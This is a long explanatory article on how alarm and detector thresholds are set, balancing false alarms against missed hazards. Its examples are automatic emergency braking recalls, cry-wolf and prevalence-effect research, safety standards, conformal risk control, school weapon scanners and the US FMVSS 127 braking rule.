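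Honda told NHTSA that some CR-V and Accord owners may have misunderstood the limits of their emergency braking. Many owners wrote that dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) records the same explanation from Honda and the same complaints about dealers for the Insight and Passport. In March 2026, a federal jury in a class action rejected the contract claims but deadlocked on a California consumer-protection claim, according to the Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026).

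In July 2026, Honda issued new software for some older CR-Vs and Accords. The first version of Honda's *Product Update* (2026) attributed unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues". A week later, the revised *Product Update* dropped that phrase and said the software would "enhance driver experience" by changing when or how much the car slows down. The change in wording matters because correcting a programming error need not make a detector miss more real hazards, whereas raising its threshold usually does.

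The trucks have the worst record for harm. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts a crash in 24 of 347 reports (about 7%) and a death in one. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the truck by 5 mph. OnGuard, one of several braking systems on the trucks, had a significantly lower claim rate than Daimler's own Detroit Assurance on the same models. The claims cover only false alarms, so they can't show whether OnGuard is a better detector or just has a higher threshold.

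Hyundai's recall most directly shows how complaints can move a threshold. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), which Hyundai submitted, covers 421,078 vehicles and attributes the early braking to camera software that Hyundai had "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes. In each of the four crashes, a closely following vehicle rear-ended a Hyundai. The remedy is software tuned "to better align with operator expectation" on when the car brakes and how close it gets to the vehicle ahead.

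Hyundai opened its investigation in January 2025 after an owner complained to the regulator. An owner whose car stops in time for a real hazard has no reason to write in. In March 2026 Hyundai proposed a service campaign, which is less formal than a recall, and it decided on a recall in May after hearing back from NHTSA. The recall report lists the number of crashes that early braking may have caused, but it doesn't estimate how many the same braking prevented, or how many of those the new tuning will fail to prevent. The recall may still be right, since braking much earlier than necessary adds danger and little protection.

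Annoyed drivers can also switch a system off, which reduces its recall to zero. Reagan and colleagues (2018), at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, checked cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but systems that warn of lane drift or steer the car back were on in only 51%. Lane systems intervene far more often, which probably explains much of the gap, though some cars also turn crash prevention back on at every start. Drivers disabling a system is therefore a real risk for lane warnings, but much less of one for emergency braking as makers had tuned it by then.

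### Do people stop responding to unreliable alarms?

People who leave a detector on may still learn to ignore it after repeated false alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If the effect is strong, suppressing false alarms can save lives even when the detector then misses more hazards.

In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. If drivers did the same with a warning that caught 95% of hazards but was right 25% of the time, they would respond to about 24% of hazards. With a higher threshold, the warning might catch 80% of hazards and be right 75% of the time. It would miss four times as many hazards, but drivers would respond to 60% of all hazards, more than twice as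 many as before.

That result depends on people judging an alarm only by its record. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots another source of information, a traffic display. The students watched it for possible collisions, with an alert to help them, while doing a task resembling flight control. As the alert became more prone to false alarms, the students obeyed it less often but got better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that alerts that miss conflicts appear to be harmful, and that some increase in false alarms is justified to avoid such misses.

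The best-known field study, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), found no cry-wolf effect. It analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the study found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or reacted to them later. A companion paper on five facilities, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), also found no link between false alerts and aircraft actually coming too close. With only five facilities to compare, the study could have missed a modest effect.

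Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, which helps to explain the result. They were watching the same aircraft on their own screens, so they could check an alert against what they already knew. When conflicts were harder to visualise, controllers depended more on the system but complied less with its alerts. Wickens and colleagues saw no need for substantial changes to the alert's algorithms and suggested concentrating on those difficult conflicts.

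Estimates of how many air-traffic alerts are useless vary. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts between airports were nuisances. For altitude warnings, the type the FAA inhibited on Guam, they estimated 91% between airports and 61% near them. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded. A correct alert could look like a nuisance if the controller had already solved the problem and so didn't respond, which means the true shares may be lower.

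Frequent false alarms might also make people distrust other alarms that are reliable. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, or about one a day. It warns that if frequent false conflict alerts sound the same as altitude warnings, controllers may start to ignore both.

The evidence that people stop responding is much stronger in hospitals. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive effects and 4 a mixture. Frequent false alarms interrupted staff and added to their work. Some nurses ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and staff sometimes disabled alarms deliberately. These counts don't measure the size of the effect, but the behaviour matches the cry-wolf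 effect. A nurse with several patients can't watch each one the way a controller watches a screen, and so has less evidence to check an unreliable alarm against.

The evidence on drivers is mixed. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite studies in which false alarms reduced compliance with warnings. They also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning than without one, even when more than 20% of warnings were false. A warning that gives the wrong location seems to be worse than a false beep. In earlier experiments they describe, pointing to the wrong place on the screen drastically reduced people's accuracy at locating hazards.

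Song and Wolfe also tested early warnings by showing 46 young drivers short dashcam clips and asking on which side a hazard appeared. When a beep came half a second before the hazard began, drivers located the hazard an average of 77 milliseconds after it began, compared with 289 milliseconds when the beep and the hazard coincided. At 70 mph, a car travels almost 7 metres in the time saved. However, drivers were about three percentage points less accurate with the early beep than with no warning.

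An earlier warning has to rely on weaker evidence. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts and Their Impact* points out that the threat is also more likely to disappear by itself after an early warning, which makes the warning a false alarm. A designer who insists on few false alarms will therefore tend to choose late warnings.

Together, these studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect is weak in people who can see the hazard for themselves and strong in people who can't. Like the controllers, a driver who is watching the road can ignore a false warning and still respond to a true one. A driver looking at a phone has to judge a warning almost entirely by the alarm's past accuracy.

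### Who notices each error

A team tuning a detector has far better data on false alarms than on misses. A false alarm happens at a known moment, and the user notices it, whereas a miss triggers nothing in the detector. With automatic braking, if the driver brakes in time, the miss may leave no trace, and the driver may not realise that the car would not have braked.

A hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars shows how much more feedback false alarms can generate than missed hazards. Each car covers 10,000 miles a year, and its driver experiences phantom braking about once in that time. The cars miss a real hazard once every 100,000 miles, but the driver brakes in 99.9% of these cases.

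| Per year | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phantom braking | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Missed hazards | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Crashes after a miss | 10 | 20 |

The update looks like a clear success because complaints should fall by about half. The ten additional crashes would be almost impossible to detect. At about two police-reported crashes per million miles, roughly the US average, the fleet would have about 2,000 crashes a year anyway, and chance typically moves that number by about 45 either way.

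The update could still prevent more crashes than it causes. If one in 1,000 phantom brakings leads to a rear-end crash, the update prevents 50 crashes and causes 10. If the rate is one in 10,000, it prevents five and causes 10. A team that only counts complaints can't tell which case it is in.

Manufacturers don't always hear about crashes either. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. Ford's cars send data to the company, but the data doesn't show whether the airbags have deployed.

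Manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a system that both steers and controls speed was in use within the previous 30 seconds. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 of these incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine other makers reported fewer than ten each. In 83% of its reports, Tesla had learned of the crash from the car itself, whereas Ford learned of at most two of its 35 incidents that way. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database probably undercounts such crashes. A maker whose cars don't alert it to crashes can therefore appear to have fewer misses than one whose cars do.

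Drivers complain about some misses, as BlueCruise owners did, but only when they notice that the car has failed to slow down. Training on dismissed alerts can make the imbalance worse, because those labels never correct a miss.

An adversary can exploit the same pressure by setting off false alarms on purpose until the operators turn the detector down.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* observes that designers in almost all safety-related workplaces follow a fail-safe approach, setting thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. This makes sense for a company that makes patient monitors, because it may be sued over a missed cardiac arrest, while nurses bear most of the burden of the resulting false alarms. The nurses may then suppress the alarms themselves by turning them off. In that case, the pressure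 towards fewer alarms acts on the ward instead of at the company, and it leaves even fewer records.

Tests can push car makers the other way by exposing misses. According to the NTSB, a US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require emergency braking to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at up to about 90 mph. The requirements also apply at night. A car that ignored every stopped vehicle at motorway speed would fail, even if its owners rarely complained.

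### How safety standards rate the two errors

Engineering standards can add to the imbalance if they rely on a driver to deal with whatever the car misses. Under ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in car electronics, engineers rate each possible failure on three scales. Severity runs from 1 to 3, and exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) runs from 1 to 4. Controllability runs from 1, where at least 99% of people could avoid harm, to 3, where fewer than 90% could.

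The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding them gives the same result. A total of 10 puts the failure in class D, which has the strictest requirements for design and testing. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give classes C, B and A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. The ratings below are illustrative, since each company assigns its own.

| Failure on a motorway | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
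| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full braking for no reason, with a car close behind | 3 | 4 | 3 | Class D |
| No braking for a stopped vehicle, driver expected to brake | 3 | 2 | 1 | Quality management |
| No braking for a stopped vehicle, no driver to rely on | 3 | 2 | 3 | Class B |

Phantom braking gets a high rating because another vehicle is often close behind, and its driver may not have time to react. Missed braking gets a low rating because drivers rarely come across a stopped vehicle on a motorway, and because the standard lets engineers assume the driver will respond. That assumption alone lowers the rating from class B to ordinary quality management.

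The difference is partly reasonable. A car without emergency braking also fails to brake for stopped vehicles, and nobody calls it defective, whereas phantom braking is a danger the system creates. But the ratings also affect the design. A maker can reduce the severity of phantom braking by limiting how hard or how long the car may brake, but the same limit applies when the hazard is real.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it doesn't apply to a car that misses a hazard while working as designed, as with Ford's rule for stopped vehicles. A companion standard, ISO 21448, fills this gap by covering danger from the limits of sensors and software, and from foreseeable misuse such as a driver trusting the system too much. It applies to misses as well as false alarms, but even here false alarms received early attention. Its preliminary 2019 version included a worked example of how to define and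 validate an acceptable false-alarm rate for emergency braking.

Under either standard, a low rating for missed braking depends on the assumption that the driver will respond. Research on how people search for rare things gives reason to doubt that assumption.

### Why supervisors miss rare hazards too

People who look for something miss it more often when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, much as a security officer searches a bag. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. After many images without a tool, people gave up the search sooner and became more willing to answer "no", even though the tools were no harder to see.

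Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People seem to raise their threshold when hazards are rare, as the cost-optimal rule does, but they don't seem to lower it enough when a miss would be disastrous.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier remedy by Wolfe and colleagues was imperfect because it raised false alarms as well as correct detections. The researchers looked instead for people who are naturally good at finding rare targets. Those who searched well when targets were common also tended to make fewer false alarms, which suggests that they were better at telling targets from other objects, not just readier to say "yes". But the correlation was only −0.32, which explains about a tenth of the variation between people. Choosing better searchers would therefore help only a little.

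The prevalence effect can be an argument for suppressing alarms when people review them. Suppose a detector passes on 95% of hazards, but only 1% of its alarms are real. If the reviewers miss 30% of the real ones, as Wolfe's volunteers did, the detector and reviewers together catch 67% of hazards. With a higher threshold, the detector might pass on only 80% of hazards, but half of its alarms would be real. The reviewers would then miss 7% of the real ones, and together they would catch 74% of hazards.

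A driver supervising a car doesn't get this benefit, because they have to watch the whole road, not just the alarms. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva et al., 2022) tested the effect with videos of real traffic. People missed 57% of sudden hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one, and hazards are much rarer than that on a real road. But the 57% isn't an estimate of how often drivers fail, because the videos were brief and nobody was in danger, while a driver approaching a stopped car on a straight road may have many seconds to notice it.

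Automation means drivers have to respond to hazards even less often. If a car deals with 99 of every 100 hazards by itself, the driver has to step in for only one. Making the car better at handling common hazards can therefore make the driver worse at handling the rare ones it misses.

The invented detector with two kinds of hazard shows that the harm from raising the threshold depends heavily on how often drivers fail to respond. The detector misses 63% of the rare kind at the lower threshold and 86% at the higher one. If drivers fail to respond to 1% of hazards, independently of the detector, raising the threshold increases the share of rare hazards that both miss from 0.6% to 0.9%. If drivers fail as often as the people who watched the videos, that share rises from 36% to 49%. Real drivers' failure rate is probably somewhere in between, but an engineer who assumes 1% could wrongly judge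 the higher threshold almost harmless.

Even these figures are too low if the car and the driver tend to miss the same hazards. An unlit car at night is hard for both a camera and a person to see, and a vehicle ahead can hide it from both. A driver who trusts the car may also look away for longer, and so may not be watching when the detector fails. In both fatal Ford crashes, neither the car nor its driver braked.

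## How to set the threshold

A team can resist the pressure to keep raising the threshold by deciding in advance which error to limit and how tightly, then calculating the threshold from data. The threshold depends heavily on which limit the team chooses. The table applies four rules to the invented detector with two kinds of hazard, assuming one hazard per 100,000 inputs.

| Rule | Threshold | False alarms per hazard | Recall, common kind | Recall, rare kind |
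| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimise cost, if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms | 3.42 | 31 | 94% | 8% |
| Limit the false-alarm rate to 0.1% | 3.09 | 100 | 97% | 14% |
| Limit misses to 10% of all hazards | 3.67 | 12 | 91% | 5% |
| Limit misses to 10% of each kind | 0.72 | 24,000 | over 99.9% | 90% |

### Which error to limit

To apply the cost-optimal rule, the team has to estimate the base rate and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Recall on the rare kind stays low even if these estimates are moderately wrong. For example, if a miss is really as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the best threshold falls from 3.42 to 2.95, but recall rises only from 8% to 17%.

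Limiting the false-alarm rate avoids both estimates. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, among all detectors with a given false-alarm rate, the one with the highest recall raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed value. To find the value that produces the permitted rate, the team needs only harmless data, which are plentiful. Radar's constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detectors work on the same principle. However, this method doesn't limit misses. If hazards become harder to recognise, recall falls while the threshold stays the same, and nobody has to approve the drop.

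Some limits on false alarms even favor detectors that rarely report anything. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) studies a lidar car detector that has to keep the share of wrong detections, averaged over frames, below a limit. A frame with no detections counts as zero, so a detector that reports nothing in more than 95% of frames meets a 5% limit even if all its detections in the other frames are wrong.

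The alternative is to limit the miss rate and accept the resulting false alarms. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* shows why this is better than using a conventional threshold of 0.5, at which one detector missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke and another missed 8.4%. To limit misses to 5%, the detectors needed thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42. The table gives their false-alarm rates at three miss limits, with and without a filter that ignores detections covering less than 0.1% of the image.

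| Miss limit | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8n with size filter | YOLOv5s | YOLOv5s with size filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 19.1% | 6.9% | 21.9% |

The size filter, an exclusion rule meant to remove noise, reduces false alarms at a fixed threshold. But when the threshold is set to keep misses within 1%, the filter doubles false alarms for one detector and triples them for the other. Some of the hardest images contain only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke. The filter discards that evidence, so the threshold has to drop almost to zero to catch them. A team that tested the filter only at a fixed threshold would not see this increase in false alarms.

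Some fires scored exactly zero because the detector found nothing at all. No threshold can recover those without raising an alarm on every image.

### Separate limits for each kind of hazard

A limit on total misses doesn't protect rare hazards, as the third row of the first table shows. To protect them, the team can work out the threshold that each kind of hazard needs and use the lowest. The team needs labels for past examples to do this, but not for new inputs.

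In the invented example, limiting misses of the rare kind of hazard to 10% requires a threshold of 0.72, which raises the false-alarm rate to 24%. No car could brake that often. Under the cost-optimal rule, that threshold makes sense only if missing one rare hazard is as bad as about 18 million false alarms. That ratio might be defensible if an alarm only saves a recording for later, but not if it makes the car brake hard.

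Only a better ROC curve can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms. To catch 90% of the rare hazards with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, their average score would have to be 4.4 standard deviations above that of harmless inputs, up from 2. Averaging the scores from five independent looks would achieve this, but the errors in real looks are often the same. For telling a stopped car from a bridge, a sensor that measures something new is more promising, such as 4D radar, which measures height.

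Training can also improve the curve. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) further trained a network that outlines tumours in medical images, with the miss limit built into the training goal. This cut false positives by an average of 23% to 42%, depending on the limit. Even a 42% cut would only reduce the 24% in the example to 14%, so the rare hazards there need better evidence as well as better training.

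### Conformal risk control

A threshold that misses 10% of past hazards may miss more of the next ones, especially if the team had few examples to work with. Conformal risk control corrects for this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with n examples that the model did not see in training, called the calibration set, and a limit α on the average loss. For alarms, the simplest loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. The method then uses the highest threshold t that satisfies

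[n/(n + 1)]·R(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where R(t) is the average loss on the calibration set and B is the largest loss that one example can cause. When the loss just counts misses, B is 1 and the condition becomes

(misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 stands for the next hazard, which the formula treats as a miss to be safe.

Suppose a team has recordings of 20 stopped vehicles and wants at most a 10% chance of missing the next one. The team sets the threshold at the second-lowest of the 20 scores, so the detector misses one recorded vehicle. If the next stopped vehicle comes from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it has a 2 in 21 chance, or 9.5%, of falling below the threshold. Moving the threshold up to the third-lowest score would miss two of the 20 recorded vehicles, which is exactly 10%, but the chance of missing the next one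 would be 3 in 21, or 14%. This argument doesn't assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and it works for any detector, though a poor one will raise more false alarms.

The formula also shows how much data a limit requires. A 10% limit needs at least nine examples of the hazard, a 5% limit 19 and a 1% limit 99. With fewer, the team can satisfy the formula only by raising an alarm on every input. If the team wants a separate limit for each kind of hazard, it needs that many examples of each kind.

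Even when there are enough examples to set a threshold, a small set tends to raise the false-alarm rate. With ten examples of the rare kind, a 10% limit puts the threshold at the lowest of their scores. That score would average about 0.46, which gives a false-alarm rate of 32% instead of 24%. But because the threshold depends on a single recording, the false-alarm rate could easily fall anywhere between 15% and 55%.

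The guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets, so a particular threshold can miss more than the limit allows. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with 1,000 images for calibration and a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many splits slightly exceeded 10%. A stricter method, the Neyman–Pearson umbrella algorithm, makes it likely that the chosen threshold itself meets the limit. For 95% confidence, it needs at least 29 examples for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit.

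The loss can also reflect harm, for example by counting a missed pedestrian as 1 and a missed traffic cone as 0.01. The team then limits the average loss. However, lowering the threshold must never increase the loss on any example. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can otherwise fail almost completely. A loss that counts hazards nobody responds to, instead of hazards the detector misses, could break this condition, because a lower threshold can cause more false alarms and lead people to ignore real ones (the cry-wolf effect).

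Developers also have to check which error a guarantee covers. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), some conformal methods for object detection guarantee only the accuracy of the boxes around detected objects and don't cover objects the detector missed. Of the studies it compares, only one, on lung nodules in scans, reported how many false positives came with its guaranteed recall.

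### When new hazards differ from old ones

The weakest part of the method is its assumption that future hazards will resemble those in the calibration set. That assumption is least reliable for rare hazards, because the next one may be of a kind nobody has recorded.

*CRC-Screen* (2026) measured this problem in software that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The researchers left one family of organisms at a time out of the calibration data, then compared it with the rest using total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two populations. The distance ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. In the worst case, the miss rate on the new family can exceed the limit by that distance, so a 5% limit would guarantee only a miss rate of at most 24% to 49%, depending on the family, though the real rate could be much lower. Adding examples from families already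 in the calibration data wouldn't help much, because the difference between families weakened the guarantee far more than the size of the calibration set did.

Patel and Jung found a similar problem with lidar. They chose thresholds that kept wrong detections below a limit in one condition, then applied them in another. Some thresholds let through too many wrong detections when moved from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. Others stayed within the limit only by rejecting most of the correct detections, so the driving software would never have received those detections of real cars. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary measure, did not fall in rain, so a team relying on it would have had no warning.

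Their study also shows that it is easy to overestimate the amount of data. Successive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so 1,000 frames from ten drives may provide little more information than ten independent examples. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, neither of their two public datasets was large enough to show that any limit was met. A team could calibrate separately for rain, darkness and long range, but each condition would need its own recordings of rare hazards.

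### Graded responses

A detector with one threshold either triggers its full response or does nothing. A car with several thresholds can warn the driver on weak evidence, brake gently on stronger evidence and brake hard only when a collision is likely. The rule that minimizes expected harm sets a separate threshold for each step. Moving up a step is worthwhile when the extra harm it would prevent, times the chance that the hazard is real, exceeds the extra harm it would cause, times the chance that the hazard isn't real. The numbers below are invented.

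| Response | Harm if nothing is there | Harm prevented if the hazard is real | Worthwhile above a hazard probability of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Gentle braking | 20 | 3,000 | 0.9% |
| Hard braking | 1,000 | 9,000 | 14% |

If hard braking were the car's only response, the car would do nothing until the probability reached 10%. With three responses, it starts to act at 0.1%. The threshold for hard braking rises slightly above 10%, because gentle braking already prevents some of the harm.

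Gentle braking also gives the car more time to check a doubtful detection. Suppose a car at 70 mph detects a possible obstacle 105 metres ahead and needs two seconds to confirm it. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared during those two seconds and then at 8, it stops just in time. If it doesn't brake until the two seconds are up and then brakes at 8, it hits the obstacle at about 39 mph.

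If the obstacle turns out to be a bridge, the gently braking car has slowed by 9 mph unnecessarily. That is close to the milder cases of the phantom braking that thousands of Tesla owners complained about, which caused no reported crashes. Graded responses therefore replace a few dangerous false alarms with many annoying ones. They may reduce the total harm but still increase the pressure to raise the threshold.

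An early stage is useful only if it comes in time, which Ford's warning in the Philadelphia crash did not.

### Weapon detectors in schools

Schools have had to make the same trade-off. Evolv, a US company, sells walk-through scanners meant to detect weapons without stopping people for keys and phones. In October 2022, a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner at a high school in Utica, New York, and stabbed another student. According to a November 2024 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), school officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity to detect more knives, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

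If that means half of all harmless students, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 every morning. Staff could then easily miss a knife during a search. Knives are probably harder than guns to tell from everyday metal objects, so the scanner, like the invented detector, applies one threshold to two kinds of hazard. The school's change of setting also suggests that the original threshold contributed to the miss, but doesn't prove that the higher sensitivity would have caught that knife.

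The FTC alleged that Evolv's advertising promised its scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items. A scanner can't fully do both if its sensors can't distinguish some knives from ordinary belongings. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

Omnilert sells software that looks for guns in security camera video. In January 2025, the software did not detect the gun of a student who killed a 16-year-old girl and himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. The school district said the gun was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading. A lower threshold can't help if the cameras have no usable view of a gun, so this miss is not evidence that the threshold was too high.

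In October 2025, the same company's software mistook a student's crisp packet for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police handcuffed and searched the 16-year-old. School officials said that security staff had already reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal had not noticed the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. A graded response like this one, with a human check between the software and the police, needs a reliable way to stop when an alert is cancelled, as well as a threshold for each stage.

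### A US braking standard that limits both errors

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, will give car makers in the US less freedom to choose thresholds. It requires emergency braking to work when a hazard is present and to stay mostly off in two situations where there is none. The table summarises the requirements for vehicles ahead, based on the current text of the regulation in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

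| Situation | Car's speed | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped vehicle, driver doesn't brake | 6 to 50 mph | Warn, then brake without contact |
| Stopped vehicle, driver brakes too little | 43 to 62 mph | Warn, then add enough braking to avoid contact |
| Any imminent collision with a vehicle ahead | 6 to 90 mph | Warn and brake, but contact is allowed |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 50 mph | Add less than 0.25 g of braking |
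| Gap between two parked vehicles | 50 mph | Add less than 0.25 g of braking |

The standard also includes tests with slowing vehicles and with pedestrians. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in darkness, but all the tests with vehicles ahead take place in daylight. The cars in the two fatal Ford crashes were also going too fast, at 72 and 75 mph, for the no-contact requirement to apply. A car that met the standard would have had to brake if it detected an imminent collision, but would not have had to avoid the collision.

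The limits on false alarms are much looser. Neither test includes a bridge or an overhead sign, which were the main reason for Ford's cruise-control rule, and the regulation forbids testing under any overhead structure, so a car could pass every test and still brake for bridges. The limit of 0.25 g also allows unnecessary gentle braking. Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero. NHTSA replied in its final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, that very light braking is hard to measure and unlikely to be dangerous.

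NHTSA acknowledges that two tests can't cover all the causes of false braking. It expects car makers to prevent false braking from other causes and can investigate or seek a recall if they don't, as with Hyundai's early braking. The standard therefore measures misses on a test track before a car goes on sale, while most false alarms are discovered afterwards, through complaints.

NHTSA's standard requires a car to avoid contact in every test run. Car makers wanted a car to pass if it avoided contact in, for example, five of seven runs. A car that avoids contact only 80% of the time would pass that test about 85% of the time.

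### The carmakers' objections

Carmakers argue that avoiding all contact at high speed will cause more false alarms. Part of their case follows from physics. The faster a car is going, the longer before impact it has to start braking, while the last moment at which a driver can steer around an obstacle changes much less. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, estimated that the two moments coincide at about 22 mph, 0.6 seconds before impact. At 50 mph, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared has to start 1.4 seconds before impact. For most of a second, the car must therefore brake for an obstacle that an attentive driver could still steer around, with no sure way to detect whether the driver intends to.

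NHTSA answered that a driver who has been inattentive until then is unlikely to steer safely. It cited an experiment in which an obstacle suddenly appeared 1.5 seconds ahead. 43% of the drivers only braked, 57% braked and steered, and none only steered. This is good evidence about surprised drivers, but the carmakers were also worried about drivers who have seen the obstacle and are about to change lanes.

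The agency also noted that carmakers seem to limit false alarms mainly by making their systems less sensitive at higher speeds, or "detuned". This made it optimistic that systems designed for the standard would do better. In its tests, a 2023 Toyota Corolla Hybrid avoided stopped and slower vehicles at every required speed, although Toyota had not designed it to meet the standard. This result shows that the required braking is possible, but not how often the same car brakes for nothing on the road.

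Toyota, Volkswagen and the Alliance asked NHTSA to reconsider. They warned that earlier braking would lead to more rear-end crashes, and the two carmakers proposed allowing contact at up to about 6 mph. NHTSA (2024) rejected the proposal in its response. It estimated that the change would lead to one more pedestrian death, three more serious injuries and about 2,200 more minor injuries a year, reducing the standard's benefits for pedestrians by 4.9%. Whether that loss would have been worth accepting depends on how many false alarms the change would have prevented, which the carmakers did not estimate.

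NHTSA called the predicted rise in false alarms speculative, but it had too little data to estimate a change, so it assumed in its own analysis that the rate would stay the same. Neither side could say how many false alarms the standard would cause. NHTSA had some room for error, since it expected the standard to prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year and put the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs.

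### The proposed delay to 2031

The Alliance challenged the standard in court in January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance's president had said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The court put the case on hold in February while the new US administration reviewed the standard.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA says the technology has not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline still applies unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

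The new results weaken NHTSA's earlier argument that carmakers were close to meeting the standard. In 2024, the agency cited Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests in which cars approached a stopped vehicle at 43 mph. The share of cars that avoided hitting it in every run had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. But 43 mph is well below the standard's top speeds, where carmakers have the most reason to suppress braking.

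Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking and that carmakers had more than five years to prepare. The 90% figure is weak evidence that those cars could meet the standard, since it includes systems built for much lower speeds. The group's stronger argument is that the government is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking, while delaying the standard for ordinary cars.

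NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, with 60 days for comments. Carmakers could support their objection by reporting how often the same cars brake unnecessarily at two settings, one that meets the standard and one that doesn't. If the compliant setting causes only a few more false alarms, there is little reason to weaken the no-contact requirement. If it causes many more, the extra two years will help only if carmakers use them to improve their sensors and software.

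## How to audit what was suppressed

Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because someone has to look for them among events that produced no alarm.

A team that reviews only its alarms can't calculate recall, because it doesn't know how many hazards the detector missed. With 95 correct alarms, recall is 95% if the detector missed five hazards and 50% if it missed 95.

In an audit, the team estimates how many hazards the system missed. They can search the system's discarded detections for real hazards, and they can feed the system known hazards and count how many the system misses.

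### Logging what each rule stopped

The team can search discarded detections only if it logs them. A useful log entry contains the time, the score from each sensor or model, the thresholds in use, the software version and the rule that stopped the detection. If several rules would each have stopped it, the log should list them all. Otherwise the team may remove one rule, expecting to catch more hazards, and find that another blocks the same ones.

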